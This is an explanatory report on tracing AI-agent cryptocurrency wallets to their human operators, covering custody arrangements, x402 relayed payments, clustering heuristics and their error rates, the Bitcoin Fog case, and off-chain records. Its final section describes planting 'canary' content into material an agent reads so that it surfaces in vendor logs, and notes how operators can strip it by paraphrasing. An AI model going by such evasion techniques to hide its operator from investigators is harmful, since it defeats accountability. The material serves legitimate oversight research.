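# Attributing AI-agent wallets and on-chain actions to human operators

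## What is an AI agent's wallet, and who can sign with it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carries out the steps through other software, such as a web browser or a payment service. Some agents can spend cryptocurrency from addresses on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can read. The ledger records the amount and time of each payment and the addresses that sent and received it, but not who runs the agent or whether the model chose to make the payment.

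Attribution here means linking an AI agent's wallet and its transactions to the agent's operator. An agent wallet is one or more addresses whose transactions someone claims an AI agent makes. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and can change its instructions, keys or servers, or shut it down. The signer is the person, program or company server that holds the private key and uses it to authorise transactions. Most of the difficulty in attribution arises because the operator and signer are often different parties.

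### Keys, signatures and transactions

On Ethereum, and on chains of the same design such as Base, an ordinary account begins with a private key, a random number written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Software computes a public key from it, hashes the public key and keeps the last 20 bytes as the address. The calculation cannot be reversed, so publishing the address does not reveal the private key. Opening an account costs nothing and requires no name. The Ethereum project's guide *Ethereum accounts* describes such an account as "controlled by anyone with the private keys", so the address alone does not identify who controls it.

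To spend, the signer uses the private key to compute a signature for an instruction. Other computers can check the signature against the address without seeing the key. A transaction consists of a recipient, an amount, optional data for a program on the chain, and the signature. Only transactions can change anything on the chain, as Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* explains, and each one needs an account's signature.

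A valid signature proves only that someone or something used a particular key on a particular instruction. Older documentation, such as Ethereum Homestead's *Account Types, Gas, and Transactions*, says the signature also identifies the sender and proves the sender's intention to send. That is a fair description of somebody who keeps one key and reads what they sign, but it fits an agent poorly. An agent's key may sit in a file that several people and programs can open, and signing software will sign whatever reaches it.

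Ethereum also has contract accounts, which have no private key and follow program code. A contract account used as a wallet is called a smart account. Its code can require several signatures or limit how much a particular key can spend. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents and blockchains, describes a recent Ethereum upgrade, EIP-7702, that blurs the line between the two kinds of account by letting an ordinary account take on contract code.

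### Four ways to give an agent a wallet

| Arrangement | Who can move the money | Who can block a payment | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the agent's own files | Anyone who can read the file: the program, the operator, the server's administrator, a thief | Nobody, at the level of the account | An address like any person's |
| Custodial wallet reached through an API | Whoever can log in or send the wallet company valid requests | The wallet company | An address; the company's rules stay off the chain |
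| Smart account with a limited key | The agent's key, up to a limit; the owners, beyond it | The owners, by withdrawing the permission; the code, above the limit | The owners' addresses, the agent's address and the limit |
| Wallet that needs several signatures | Any group of signers that reaches the threshold | Enough signers to leave the rest below the threshold | The signers' addresses, the threshold and which keys signed |

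The first arrangement is the simplest and the least informative, and it can also be used inside a smart account. Safe, which makes widely used smart accounts, documents a setup in which the agent's single key is the only signer. Safe discourages this setup on security grounds but says many projects choose it for simplicity. An observer who finds that an agent uses a smart account therefore cannot assume that anyone supervises the agent.

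A custodial wallet is one whose keys a company holds or manages for its customers. The agent sends requests through an API, which lets one program send instructions to another, and the company's systems produce the signature. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* says that private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure and never reach the model, and that customers can cap what an agent spends per session and per transaction. According to Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet*, the agent gets access when someone signs in with a one-time code sent by email. Control of the wallet therefore depends at least partly on access to an email inbox, which the blockchain does not record. The wallet's label is a poor guide to who holds the keys. According to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents*, Coinbase calls these wallets "non-custodial", although its own infrastructure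 keeps the keys.

Companies also separate the power to start a payment from the power to stop one. Circle's *Agent Wallets* splits the key into two shares and requires both. Circle says it cannot move funds without the user's authorisation, but it can refuse a transfer because it screens each one against sanctions rules before submission. Fireblocks, another wallet company, enforces spending caps, lists of permitted destinations and thresholds for human approval on its own systems, where they should hold even if an attacker takes over the agent's server. This matters for attribution because a payment that a person approved by hand at the wallet company looks the same on-chain as one that no person saw. These details come from the companies' descriptions of their own products, which cannot be checked on-chain.

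Limits in a smart account are easier to verify, because the code that enforces them is public. In Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury*, the owners name the agent's address as a delegate and grant it an allowance for a particular token, for example 100 a day of USDC, a stablecoin meant to keep the value of one US dollar. MetaMask, a wallet maker, similarly lets a user permit another signer to carry out transactions without the user approving each one. The blockchain TON uses a cruder limit. In TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, the agent's key has complete control of whatever the agent's own wallet holds, so the owner limits the risk by putting little money in. The owner also keeps a separate key and can use it to revoke or replace the agent's key. TON calls the agent's key the "operator key", which can be confusing because "operator" usually means the human party, who here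 holds the other key.

If a wallet has *n* signers and needs *t* signatures, any *t* signers can approve a payment, and blocking one takes *n* − *t* + 1 refusals. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* recommends, among other set-ups, a threshold of two with three signers, the agent and two people. The agent cannot pay alone, but the two people can pay without it, so a payment from this "agent wallet" need not involve the agent. Neither person has a veto, because the agent and the other person can provide the two signatures.

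Safe also documents a wallet with two agents and two people as signers, again with a threshold of two. The two agents can propose, check and execute a payment without a person's signature. The people cannot block it by withholding their signatures, because three of the four signers would have to refuse. They would have to use their own two signatures first, for instance to move the money out.

An observer can read the signers' addresses from such a wallet but can't tell from it which ones belong to people. Safe's sample code passes the contract a plain list of addresses. The labels "agent" and "human signer" are variable names in the developer's program and aren't recorded on-chain.

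### The parties behind one transaction

Suppose a user asks an AI research assistant for a market report, and the assistant buys some data to write it. A small company operates the assistant using open-source code, whose developer doesn't know the company or the user. A model vendor supplies the language model that chooses the data seller. A wallet company's server signs the payment. A relayer, which is an address that submits someone else's signed instruction and pays the fee, then puts the payment on the chain.

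The payment would not have happened in that form without each of these six parties, but only the wallet and the relayer contribute an address. One party can also fill several roles. A hobbyist who writes an agent, runs it at home and types its instructions is its developer, operator and user. Coinbase provides agent wallets and, as Cloudflare notes in its developer documentation, also runs a public service that relays payments, so it may fill two of the six roles.

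### One x402 payment, step by step

x402 is a protocol by which software pays for a web resource with a stablecoin transfer. Its name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved long ago and hardly anyone used. The company that runs the relayer is called a facilitator in x402. The steps below follow x402's *Facilitator*, a page of the protocol's documentation, and the figures come from the worked example in version 2 of the x402 specification.

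1. **Request.** The buyer's software, the client, asks a server for some market data.
2. **Payment terms.** The server answers with code 402 and its terms: 10,000 units of USDC, which is one cent, payable to the seller's address on a named network.
3. **Signed authorisation.** The client signs a message with six fields: the payer's address, the seller's address, the amount, a time from which the message is valid, a time at which it expires, and a random number that prevents reuse. In the example the message is good for 65 seconds. The client repeats its request and attaches the message.
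4. **Verification.** The server, or the facilitator on its behalf, checks the signature, the payer's balance, the amount and the time window, and confirms that everything matches the terms.
5. **Submission.** The server prepares the data and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator's relayer wraps the client's message in a transaction of its own, pays the network fee and sends it to the USDC contract.
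6. **Settlement.** The contract moves the money, the facilitator returns the transaction's identifier and the payer's address, and the server delivers the data.

USDC follows *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020), a standard proposed for transfers of this kind. The decisive check happens in the last step, when the contract works out which address produced the signature and rejects the transfer unless that address is the payer named in the message. The contract also rejects expired and reused messages. It then writes an event called AuthorizationUsed, with the payer's address and the random number, to the public log. The relayer can submit or withhold the message but cannot change the amount or the recipient, because the signature covers both.

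The finished transaction contains the addresses of the relayer, the payer and the seller. A casual reader might take the address in the sender field for the buyer's, but it is the relayer's. The payer's address is the one that signed the authorisation, and it appears in both the event and the token transfer. The seller's address appears in the token transfer. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of x402 payments, separates these roles before counting anything, and reports that 129 relayer addresses on Base submitted payments for 491,587 payers. Kim and colleagues warn that somebody watching the queue of pending transactions could also copy an authorisation and submit it first, in which case the sender would be someone with no part in the payment.

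The specification has fields for the payer's and seller's addresses, but none for the operator, who directs the payer. Ling and colleagues define the operator as the economic entity that may control many payer wallets and receiving addresses at once, and they stress that nothing on the chain marks this control.

Nothing marks the payer as an agent either. Fireblocks explains that the client in an x402 exchange "can be a browser, a script, or an AI agent". The chain also does not show that a payment used x402, because the web exchange happens off-chain and the transfer looks like any other relayed transfer of this type. Ling and colleagues had to identify x402 payments indirectly, by matching the event against lists of known facilitators.

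### Control and decision

The question "who is behind this wallet?" can have two meanings. Attribution of control means identifying who can direct or stop the wallet. Attribution of decision means identifying who or what chose a particular action, which could be a model, a fixed script, the operator, or an outsider who influenced the agent.

Public descriptions of agents tend to conflate control of a wallet with decisions about how to use it. The Ethereum website's page *AI agents* states that agents such as Luna and AIXBT "control their own onchain wallet", and that Luna selected the winners of a contest on the social network X and paid them from its wallet. Testing the first claim, which is about control, would mean finding out whether anyone else holds a key, can log in to the wallet service or can switch the agent off. Testing the second, which is mostly about decisions, would mean seeing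 how the winners were picked. The page links to Luna's wallet, where transfers can confirm that the winners received money but not who controls the wallet or how the winners were picked.

The party that controls a wallet may not be the one that decides on a particular payment. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only advises. At the second, it carries out types of transaction that people have approved in advance, and people decide on exceptions. At the third, it acts within a policy and people periodically review the results. At the highest, people set only goals and constraints. The operator still has control at this level because it can rewrite the goals or stop the program, but the model makes the individual decisions. Special hardware can offer evidence that a certain program produced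 a signature without revealing who deployed the program.

An investigator who wants to get from a transaction to a responsible person, and then to a decision, has to make a chain of inferences:

- **From transaction to address.** The signature settles this, provided the investigator reads the payer and not the relayer. It is the only step that rests on mathematics.
- **From address to cluster.** A cluster is a group of addresses that an analyst infers to be linked, often because one address supplied the first money to all of them. Ling and colleagues treat common funding as grounds for a cluster but never as proof of a single controller, because wallet companies legitimately top up many customers' agents from one treasury.
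- **From cluster to account.** Somewhere off the chain there may be a customer record at a wallet company, an exchange or a hosting firm. Reaching it takes that firm's data, or a public trace such as a website that advertises the address.
- **From account to person.** The name on an account may belong to an employee, a shell company or someone who sold the login. Evidence of who actually used it has to come from elsewhere.
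- **From person to decision.** A person with sole control of a wallet may have chosen the payment, written a script that made it inevitable, or left the choice to a model. Only records of the agent's instructions, its outputs and any human approvals bear on that.

Uncertainty accumulates along the chain. If each of the last four steps were right nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones were right, the whole chain would be right only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). These figures are invented, but the probabilities multiply in any real case, so strong evidence at one step cannot make up for a guess at the next.

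## How are wallets grouped under one operator, and how often is the grouping wrong?

An operator can open any number of addresses, so an investigator who has found one agent wallet usually wants to know which others the same operator controls. Analysts use clustering rules, also called heuristics, to group addresses that share a trace one owner would tend to leave on several addresses but strangers would rarely have in common. The oldest rules come from Bitcoin, whose design makes them more reliable than most rules are on Ethereum.

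### Shared inputs and change on Bitcoin

A Bitcoin wallet holds separate sums, each tied to the address that received it, and the owner has to spend each sum whole. If someone with 0.3 bitcoin at one address and 0.4 at another wants to pay 0.6, the wallet software lists both sums as inputs of one transaction. The network accepts the transaction only if it is signed with the key of every input address. Under the shared-input rule, analysts infer that one party controls both addresses. *Tracking Mixed Bitcoins* (2020) gives the signature requirement as the reason for the rule. If addresses A and B are inputs of one transaction, and B and C are inputs of a later one, all three go into one cluster.

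About 0.1 bitcoin remains in this example. The software normally returns it to the payer at a new address, called the change address, and a second rule adds that address to the payer's cluster. To apply this rule, the analyst has to guess which output is the change. *Towards Malicious address identification in Bitcoin* (2021) lists conditions that narrow the guess. For example, the address must never have appeared on the chain before and must not also be one of the inputs. Under further conditions, the analyst makes no guess when the history of another output makes the pattern doubtful. Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues used both rules in an influential 2013 study of Bitcoin.

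The shared-input rule can group different people as one owner, because each input to a transaction is signed separately and the signatures need not come from the same person. In a CoinJoin, several people combine their payments in one transaction so that outsiders cannot tell who paid whom, and the rule merges them all into one supposed owner. Several research groups therefore remove CoinJoin transactions before clustering, according to *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering* (2023), but they can remove only the ones they recognise.

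Even a correct cluster shows only who holds the keys. An exchange that pools its customers' coins and pays withdrawals from the pool will show up as one large owner because it holds all the keys. A company that keeps keys for its customers' agents would also show up as one owner, and the cluster would not show which customer operates which agent.

Activity on one chain can also expose links on another. *Airdrops and Privacy* (2018) examines the Clam airdrop, a giveaway of free coins to holders of Bitcoin, Litecoin and Dogecoin. To claim the coins, recipients had to reuse their existing private keys on the Clam chain. If someone who had kept two Bitcoin addresses separate then spent the matching Clam coins together, the shared-input rule would link the Bitcoin addresses. Ordinary accounts on Ethereum and Base can be matched directly, because one key produces the same address on both chains.

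### Replacement rules on Ethereum

An ordinary Ethereum transaction has one sender, so there are no shared inputs to compare. *Behavior-aware Account De-anonymization on Ethereum Interaction Graph* (2022) describes an earlier analysis that found Bitcoin's clustering methods hard to transfer for technical reasons like this one. The paper also summarises the replacements Friedhelm Victor proposed in 2020, which use exchange deposit addresses, repeated airdrop participation, and permissions to spend tokens.

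The deposit rule has the clearest logic of the three. A centralised exchange gives each customer a deposit address and forwards whatever arrives there to one of its main addresses. Because each deposit address belongs to one customer's account, two wallets that pay into the same one probably have the same owner.

Exchanges do not publish lists of their deposit addresses, so the analyst has to infer them. *Tutela* (2022), which describes an open-source privacy tool, starts from a list of the exchanges' known main addresses and searches for addresses that receive a sum and forward it to one of them. Two settings limit how much the amounts may differ and how much time may pass between the two transfers. The tool also excludes addresses already known to belong to exchanges, miners and similar services. Looser settings will find more genuine deposit addresses, but also more addresses that forwarded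 money at the right time by coincidence.

Grouping wallets because they send to the same exchange deposit address can be wrong even when the analyst has identified that address correctly. A deposit address accepts money from anyone, so a customer can give it to a client as a place to send payment, and the rule would then group the client with the customer. Agents make this error more likely. If an x402 seller names its exchange deposit address as the place to be paid, all the agents that buy from it will appear to have a common owner. *Tutela* attributes any uncertainty in the clusters to uncertainty over which addresses are deposit addresses, which seems to overlook this source of error.

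*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) applied Victor's deposit rule to all of Ethereum as of May 2023. The rule grouped 6,788,215 addresses, 2.93% of the 231.6 million that existed, into 1,410,523 entities, or about 4.8 addresses each. That percentage measures the rule's coverage, not its accuracy. The rule cannot group an agent wallet that never sends money to an exchange.

The airdrop rule groups addresses that send their airdropped tokens to the same place, because people who claim a giveaway through many addresses usually want to collect the proceeds in one. The same idea works for any group of wallets that sends its money back to one address. The permission rule links two addresses when one authorises the other to spend its Ethereum tokens, which people often do between their own accounts. This suits some agents well, since an owner who grants an agent an allowance from a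 smart account creates a public link between the two. But if many customers authorise one company's address, the rule groups them all under one operator.

Investigators rely most on common funding to group agent wallets under one operator. A new Ethereum address can do very little until someone sends it money, and that person is often the owner. Ling and colleagues note that studies of fake trading and of people posing as many users repeatedly found common funding to be among the strongest on-chain signals. Their method groups wallets that share the exact same funder, which often sent each wallet the same fixed amount. Popular exchanges fund enormous numbers of unrelated people, so the method does not link wallets through them.

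Ling and colleagues also group wallets whose addresses share an improbable ending. Software can generate keys until one gives an address with a chosen suffix, and an operator may produce a whole batch this way. Longer matches are stronger evidence. A given four-character ending occurs by chance in one address out of 65,536, so seven or eight of the 491,587 x402 payers on Base would have it even if they were unconnected. A given eight-character ending occurs by chance once in about 4.3 billion addresses, so a match that long is very unlikely to be an accident, although a stranger could still copy the ending on purpose.

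A shared deployer can link contracts in a similar way. The chain records which address created each contract, so ten contracts that a developer deploys from one address all have the same creator. This link is useful for contracts that somebody deployed individually, but it means little for smart accounts that a wallet company creates for its customers through a single contract, because thousands of unrelated customers' accounts then have the same deployer.

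The remaining rules rely on habit. Ferenc Béres and colleagues tested three habits in *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020): the hours at which an account is active, the fee it offers for each unit of computation, and its position in the network of transactions. For the first, they calculated the mean, median and standard deviation of each account's timestamps and counted its transactions in each part of the day. Two accounts with similar results might belong to one person, because a person sleeps at the same hours whichever account they use. To check their guesses, they used the 129 names with exactly two addresses in the Ethereum Name Service, which lets people attach readable names to addresses.

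Those 129 pairs give the researchers known answers, which are rare in this field. But the sample is unusual, because the owners had attached both addresses to one public name and presumably weren't trying to hide the link. An operator who wants to hide it can easily change each wallet's active hours and fees.

### What agent wallets do to these rules

Almost every rule above assumes that strangers behave differently from one another and pay for themselves. Agent wallets often break both assumptions.

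Ling and colleagues point out that a wallet company's treasury topping up its customers' agents looks the same on-chain as one operator funding a set of wallets to trade with itself. If a company has 5,000 customers, the common-funder rule may therefore combine them into one operator who does not exist. The rule will also tend to count one operator who opens wallets at three companies as three operators.

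Relayers cause a similar problem with fees. On Ethereum, when one address keeps paying another's transaction costs, this ordinarily suggests that the two are linked. It doesn't in x402, because each relayer address on Base served about 3,800 payers on average, or more if some payers used several. Ling and colleagues leave relayers out of their payment graph because a relayer touches every payment it forwards and would join unrelated operators into one group. Fee habits don't help with grouping either, because the relayer's software sets the fee, and differences between two x402 payers' fees therefore reflect their facilitators.

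Automation then removes much of the remaining evidence. An agent on a server can run all day without the gap that sleep leaves in a person's activity, and two strangers who run the same open-source agent on its default schedule will have wallets that are active at the same minutes. Payment amounts match too. If a data seller charges a tenth of a cent per request, every honest customer sends long runs of identical tiny payments. An investigator of an ordinary market would take these for the work of a script, but scripts are normal in this market.

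Ling and colleagues argue that only one test still works, which is checking whether the money ever reaches someone outside the cluster. Suppose a treasury funds 300 wallets, the wallets pay a seller, and the seller sends its revenue back to the treasury. The first transfer could be a customer funding its own wallets. But in a normal x402 payment, the facilitator passes the money to the seller and never returns it to whoever funded the buyer. Someone must therefore have added the last transfer deliberately. A later section gives the results of applying this test to x402 payments.

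The test is better at detecting circular payments than at identifying who controls them. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that where some money leaves a cluster, a wallet company's internal bookkeeping could have produced the same pattern. An operator who knows about the test can also send the takings through an exchange, which mixes them with other customers' money. A method that stops tracing at exchanges will not find the loop.

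### What is known about error rates

A clustering rule can miss addresses that belong together or join addresses that do not. To measure either error, researchers need ground truth, a set of addresses whose owners they already know, but they seldom have it. Eight years after Meiklejohn and colleagues' study, Möser and Narayanan (2021) observed in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* that the field relied on heuristics that nobody had rigorously evaluated. They assembled a set of Bitcoin transactions in which the change output was known, used it to test each existing change rule, and developed a way to predict the change output with few false positives.

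*Airdrops and Privacy* cites an experiment in which the shared-input rule alone identified more than 69% of the addresses in the wallets of lightweight clients, which are programs that use Bitcoin without storing the whole chain. That is a good result for such a simple rule, but it measures only the first kind of error, the addresses the rule missed (up to three in ten). It doesn't measure how many addresses belonging to other people the rule would wrongly include.

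A single false link can cause many errors because it merges two whole clusters. If each cluster has 500 addresses, the link creates 250,000 false pairs. In the extreme case, which Möser and Narayanan call cluster collapse, a few errors merge many separate owners into one giant cluster. They developed ways to detect and prevent this. The risk also grows quickly with the number of wallets compared. Among 10,000 wallets there are almost 50 million pairs, so a rule that wrongly links only one unrelated pair in a million would still produce about 50 false links.

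None of these figures applies to agent wallets. The 69% comes from people's Bitcoin wallets and a rule that doesn't work on Ethereum, and the 129 named pairs come from people who chose their own transaction times and fees. A proper test would need a list of agent wallets with their true operators. A wallet company has part of this list in its customer records and could let researchers check their clusters against it without publishing any names. The same method could test a commercial tracing tool, provided the vendor had not seen the addresses beforehand.

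### The dispute in *United States v. Sterlingov*

The lack of an error rate became a legal question in the case of Roman Sterlingov. US prosecutors charged him with money laundering and unlicensed money transmission for allegedly operating Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that pooled its customers' bitcoin so that outsiders could not easily match deposits with withdrawals. Two government experts, Luke Scholl of the FBI and Elizabeth Bisbee of the tracing company Chainalysis, relied on Reactor, Chainalysis's clustering software. The defence asked the court to exclude everything that came from Reactor.

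American federal courts screen expert evidence under Rule 702 and the *Daubert* test. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) explains that the judge considers whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, whether it has a known or potential error rate, and whether specialists accept it. These factors are flexible, so a judge can admit evidence from a method that fails one of them. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test* quotes an official note to the rule's 2023 amendment, which says the judge should receive an estimate of the error rate "where possible".

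The defence attacked Reactor on most of these points. It called the software "junk science" that had not been peer reviewed and had no known error rate. Its expert Jonelle Still, who worked at the rival tracing firm CipherTrace, filed a 41-page report that called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable". She also objected that no standards body oversees such companies, according to Fortune (2024). Chainalysis resisted requests for its source code, as Accounting Today's *Wall Street-backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial* reported.

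Much of the answer to this rested on the shared-input rule. Judge Randolph Moss explained in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) that the most widely accepted form of clustering depends on this rule, and that anyone with the public data and enough time could confirm or challenge Reactor's results for a particular cluster by hand. This reply is strong for shared inputs but weaker for the software's other rules, which include behavioural ones and some that use identifiers Chainalysis has associated with particular services.

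The government wanted to keep confidential how Reactor weighs each behaviour and which behaviours cause it to leave an address out of a cluster. It argued that criminals could use these details to avoid detection, according to court text reproduced on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. That is plausible, since the behavioural rules depend on habits that people can change. But outside researchers cannot measure the rules' error rate without these details.

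Moss ruled on the experts' testimony from the bench and explained in a written opinion dated 29 February 2024 why he had rejected the challenge to Reactor. He agreed with the defence that some of the rules had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis did not collect an error rate centrally. He nevertheless found substantial evidence that the software was "highly reliable—and, if anything, conservative", meaning that it tended to leave addresses out when in doubt. The testimony had to be "more likely than not" to meet the requirements of the rule, and the defence could still dispute Reactor's accuracy before the jury. The jury convicted Sterlingov on all counts, the U.S. Department of Justice announced.

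On 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Bitcoin Fog conviction. Keely (2026), in *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, reported that the court found the forensic evidence linking the defendant to the service sufficiently reliable. According to Index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog appeal tests DOJ theory*, the judges at the hearing had examined a method other than address clustering, in which an FBI investigator linked accounts because people had logged in to them from the same internet addresses. One judge repeatedly pressed the government on the statistical basis for that inference. The ruling is therefore not a verdict on address clustering alone.

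The case is of limited help in clustering agent wallets. Moss found the method likely enough to be reliable, but he did not measure how often it was wrong. The part of the method that anyone can check by hand also depends on several keys signing one Bitcoin transaction, and a common funder on Base provides no equivalent evidence. Identifying the mixer's addresses did not show who ran it. Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, focused on that gap, claiming in an interview that no evidence showed his client had ever operated Bitcoin Fog, but the jury disagreed.

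### Why a good rule can be wrong half the time

Even when a grouping rule's error rates are known, an investigator can't judge how far to trust a particular link without also knowing roughly what share of the candidate wallets belong to the operator. In a hypothetical search of 10,000 candidates, 100 belong to the operator. The rule catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags 95 of the operator's wallets and 99 of the 9,900 that belong to other people. Only 95 of the 194 flagged wallets, or 49%, are the operator's. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the rule as 98.96% accurate, because it classifies that share of all candidates correctly.

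The false links outnumber the true ones because strangers' wallets far outnumber the operator's. A wider search makes this worse. If the same 100 wallets were among the 491,587 x402 payers on Base, the rule would flag about 4,915 strangers, and fewer than 2% of its links would be right. If the investigator had good reason to search only 500 wallets, including the operator's 100, the rule would flag four strangers, and 96% of its links would be right. In a real case nobody knows beforehand how many wallets the operator has, so an honest analyst would calculate the result for several guesses.

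A second signal can remove most of the wrong links. Suppose it is independent of the first but much weaker, appearing in 80% of the operator's wallets and 5% of other people's. If the investigator keeps only wallets that show both signals, 76 of the operator's wallets remain (80% of 95), along with about five of other people's (5% of 99). About 94% of the links are now right, but the search has lost 19 more of the operator's wallets.

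Before any test, the odds that a given candidate belongs to the operator are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears in the operator's wallets divided by how often it appears in other wallets. The first signal's ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, which raises the odds to 95 to 99. The second's is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, which raises them to 1,520 to 99, or about 15 to 1.

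Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the second ratio holds among wallets that have already shown the first signal, and with agent wallets it often does not. Suppose the first signal is a common funder, and the 99 false links are other customers of the wallet company that funded the operator's agents. The investigator then notices that most of the flagged wallets received exactly 50 USDC as their first payment, and counts this as a second signal. Such a match might be rare across the whole chain, but the company's treasury sends 50 USDC to nearly every new customer. The match therefore appears in, say, 90% of both the operator's wallets and the strangers' wallets that the first rule flagged. The second ratio among the flagged wallets is 1, so the match does not change the odds.

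| Evidence, with 100 operator wallets among 10,000 | Operator's wallets kept | Strangers' wallets kept | Share of links that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| First signal and an independent second one | 76 | 5 | 94% |
| First signal and a second one from the same treasury | 86 | 89 | 49% |

An investigator who treated the treasury's two traces as independent would report odds of 15 to 1 or better when the true odds are close to even. Adding a third trace from the same source, such as top-ups that all arrive within a minute of one another, would raise the claimed odds again without improving the evidence. To catch this error, the investigator can take the most likely innocent explanation for the first trace and ask whether it would also produce the second. A shared wallet company, for example, would explain a common funder, equal amounts and simultaneous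 top-ups, but not why the same person's website advertises two of the addresses.

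## Which records outside the blockchain lead to a named person?

Investigators can link a cluster of agent wallets to a named person only by matching one of its addresses or payments to a record kept outside the blockchain. Several companies usually hold such records, which can lead to different people. In *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*, TRM Labs, which sells tracing software, tells investigators to establish separately who controlled the wallet, who configured the agent and who profited from it. This advice is sound because one person may hold the key while another pays for the server and a third writes the instructions.

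| Record | Who holds it | How an investigator gets it | Whom it identifies best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Exchange | Legal demand that names an address or transaction | Whoever funded the wallet or cashed out |
| Wallet account | Wallet company | Legal demand that names an address | Whoever can log in and have payments signed |
| Hosting and domain bills | Hosting firm, domain registrar | Legal demand; sometimes a public register | The payer of the bills |
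| Code repository | Code-hosting site | Public reading; legal demand for login data | The author of the code |
| Social account that publishes an address | Social platform | Public reading; legal demand for login data | Whoever runs the account |
| Model logs | Model vendor | Legal demand, once the investigator can point to an account or session | The payer for the model, and often the instructions themselves |

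### What each record can establish

Anyone can read a public repository or social account. The other records are mostly customer files, which private investigators normally can't obtain without the company's help or a court case. Police and prosecutors can compel disclosure. In the United States, they can use a subpoena to get a subscriber's name, address, means of payment and connection times from an internet company, but they generally need a warrant for the content of stored communications, which would probably include an agent's logged prompts. If the company is abroad, the request may have to pass between governments, which can take months.

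Exchanges are the usual starting point because most of them have to check their customers' identities. If a customer withdrew money to an agent wallet, the exchange knows who requested the withdrawal and normally holds that person's identity document and bank details. Those records identify who funded the wallet but not who holds its key, because a customer can enter any address as the destination. A deposit from the wallet to an exchange is weaker evidence, since anyone can pay into a customer's deposit address.

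For a custodial wallet, the wallet company's records come closer to showing who controls the wallet. The company can find the customer from the address, and its logs may show who logged in, where the agent's requests came from and whether a person approved a payment manually. But a company that requires only an email address to sign up may have no verified name, in which case the investigator has to send a second demand to the email provider.

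If the private key is stored on the agent's own server, no wallet company has records on the operator, so the hosting firm becomes more important. It has records of who paid for the server, and a copy of the disk may contain both the private key and the agent's instructions. The payer could be a contractor or an employee with a company card rather than the operator. Domain registrars hold similar records for the agent's website, although they now leave most private owners' names out of the public register.

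A code repository may contain an agent's wallet address and instructions, along with the names of the people who wrote them. But this evidence is easy to misread, because Git, the software behind most repositories, lets contributors enter any name and email address, and strangers can copy open-source code with the address still in it. If somebody uploaded a file containing an address before that address first appeared on the chain, they probably had access to the key or knew someone who did. The code-hosting site's record of the upload is better evidence of timing than the date in the repository, which the contributor can set.

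A social account that publishes a wallet address raises a similar doubt, because anyone can post someone else's address. A message signed with the wallet's key, or an unusual transfer that the account announced in advance, would tie the account to the signer. The platform may have an email address, phone number and login records for whoever runs the account.

Model vendors hold the most direct evidence of what the operator told the agent to do. Their logs can include the instructions, the material the agent read and the model's replies, all linked to one paying account. A server's disk may hold the same instructions, but the operator can erase it. The vendor's log doesn't prove who typed the instructions, and the account may belong to a reseller or to someone whose login was stolen.

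When these records lead to different names, investigators often compare logins. If logins to the exchange account, the server and the model account all came from one home connection within a few minutes of each other, one person probably used all three. A judge questioned this kind of inference in the Bitcoin Fog appeal. It can fail because a family, an office or thousands of customers of a privacy service can share an internet address.

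### Tracing an agent to its vendor account

A vendor can't search millions of accounts for "the agent that made this payment", and the investigator may not know which vendor to ask. To get around this, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Owns This Agent?* that an authorized investigator put a distinctive signal, called a canary, into material the agent will read. If the agent passes this material to a vendor-hosted model, the canary appears in the vendor's logs under the operator's account.

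The simplest canary is a string that is unlikely to occur in any other session, such as an invented case number, which the vendor can find by exact text search. An operator who wants to stay hidden can defeat it with a filter that strips out codes or paraphrases everything before the model sees it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, which are properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's angry tone or a web page's resemblance to a charity's site. One such property is too common to identify a session, so the investigator plants a secret combination. The protocol has four steps:

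1. **Planting.** The investigator draws up a list of *n* properties suited to the setting, picks *k* of them at random and writes them into a reply, web page or file that the agent will read.
2. **Request.** The investigator notes when the agent read the material, and sends each participating vendor the *k* properties, a short time window around that moment and a threshold *m*.
3. **Search.** The vendor counts how many of the *k* properties appear in the input to each session that was active in the window.
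4. **Result.** The vendor ranks the sessions with at least *m* matches. It can then warn or suspend the accounts itself, or give the result to the investigator.

An investigator can easily reach an agent that answers messages, but has to guess where other agents will go next and plant canaries there. An x402 seller would be well placed to do this, because it knows which wallet is paying and chooses what data to send back. A match on the canary would connect the wallet to a vendor account. A transaction identifier might also serve as a ready-made canary, if the agent's software passes it to the model. Both uses are extrapolations, since none of the paper's tests involved a wallet.

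The tests covered three kinds of agent. One held conversations, which the researchers generated with a language model. Another read web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. The third tried to break into 15 practice websites and find a hidden piece of text on each.

In an earlier version of the paper, the search found nearly all the planted strings in unaltered chats, with almost no false matches, but only about a fifth of the strings remained after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing affected semantic canaries much less. With 20 properties planted and seven required for a match, the search identified more than 97% of the paraphrased chats and wrongly flagged about 1% of unmarked ones. On web pages, with five planted and three required, paraphrasing reduced detection from nearly 100% to 82%, and there were practically no false matches among about 7,000 unmarked pages.

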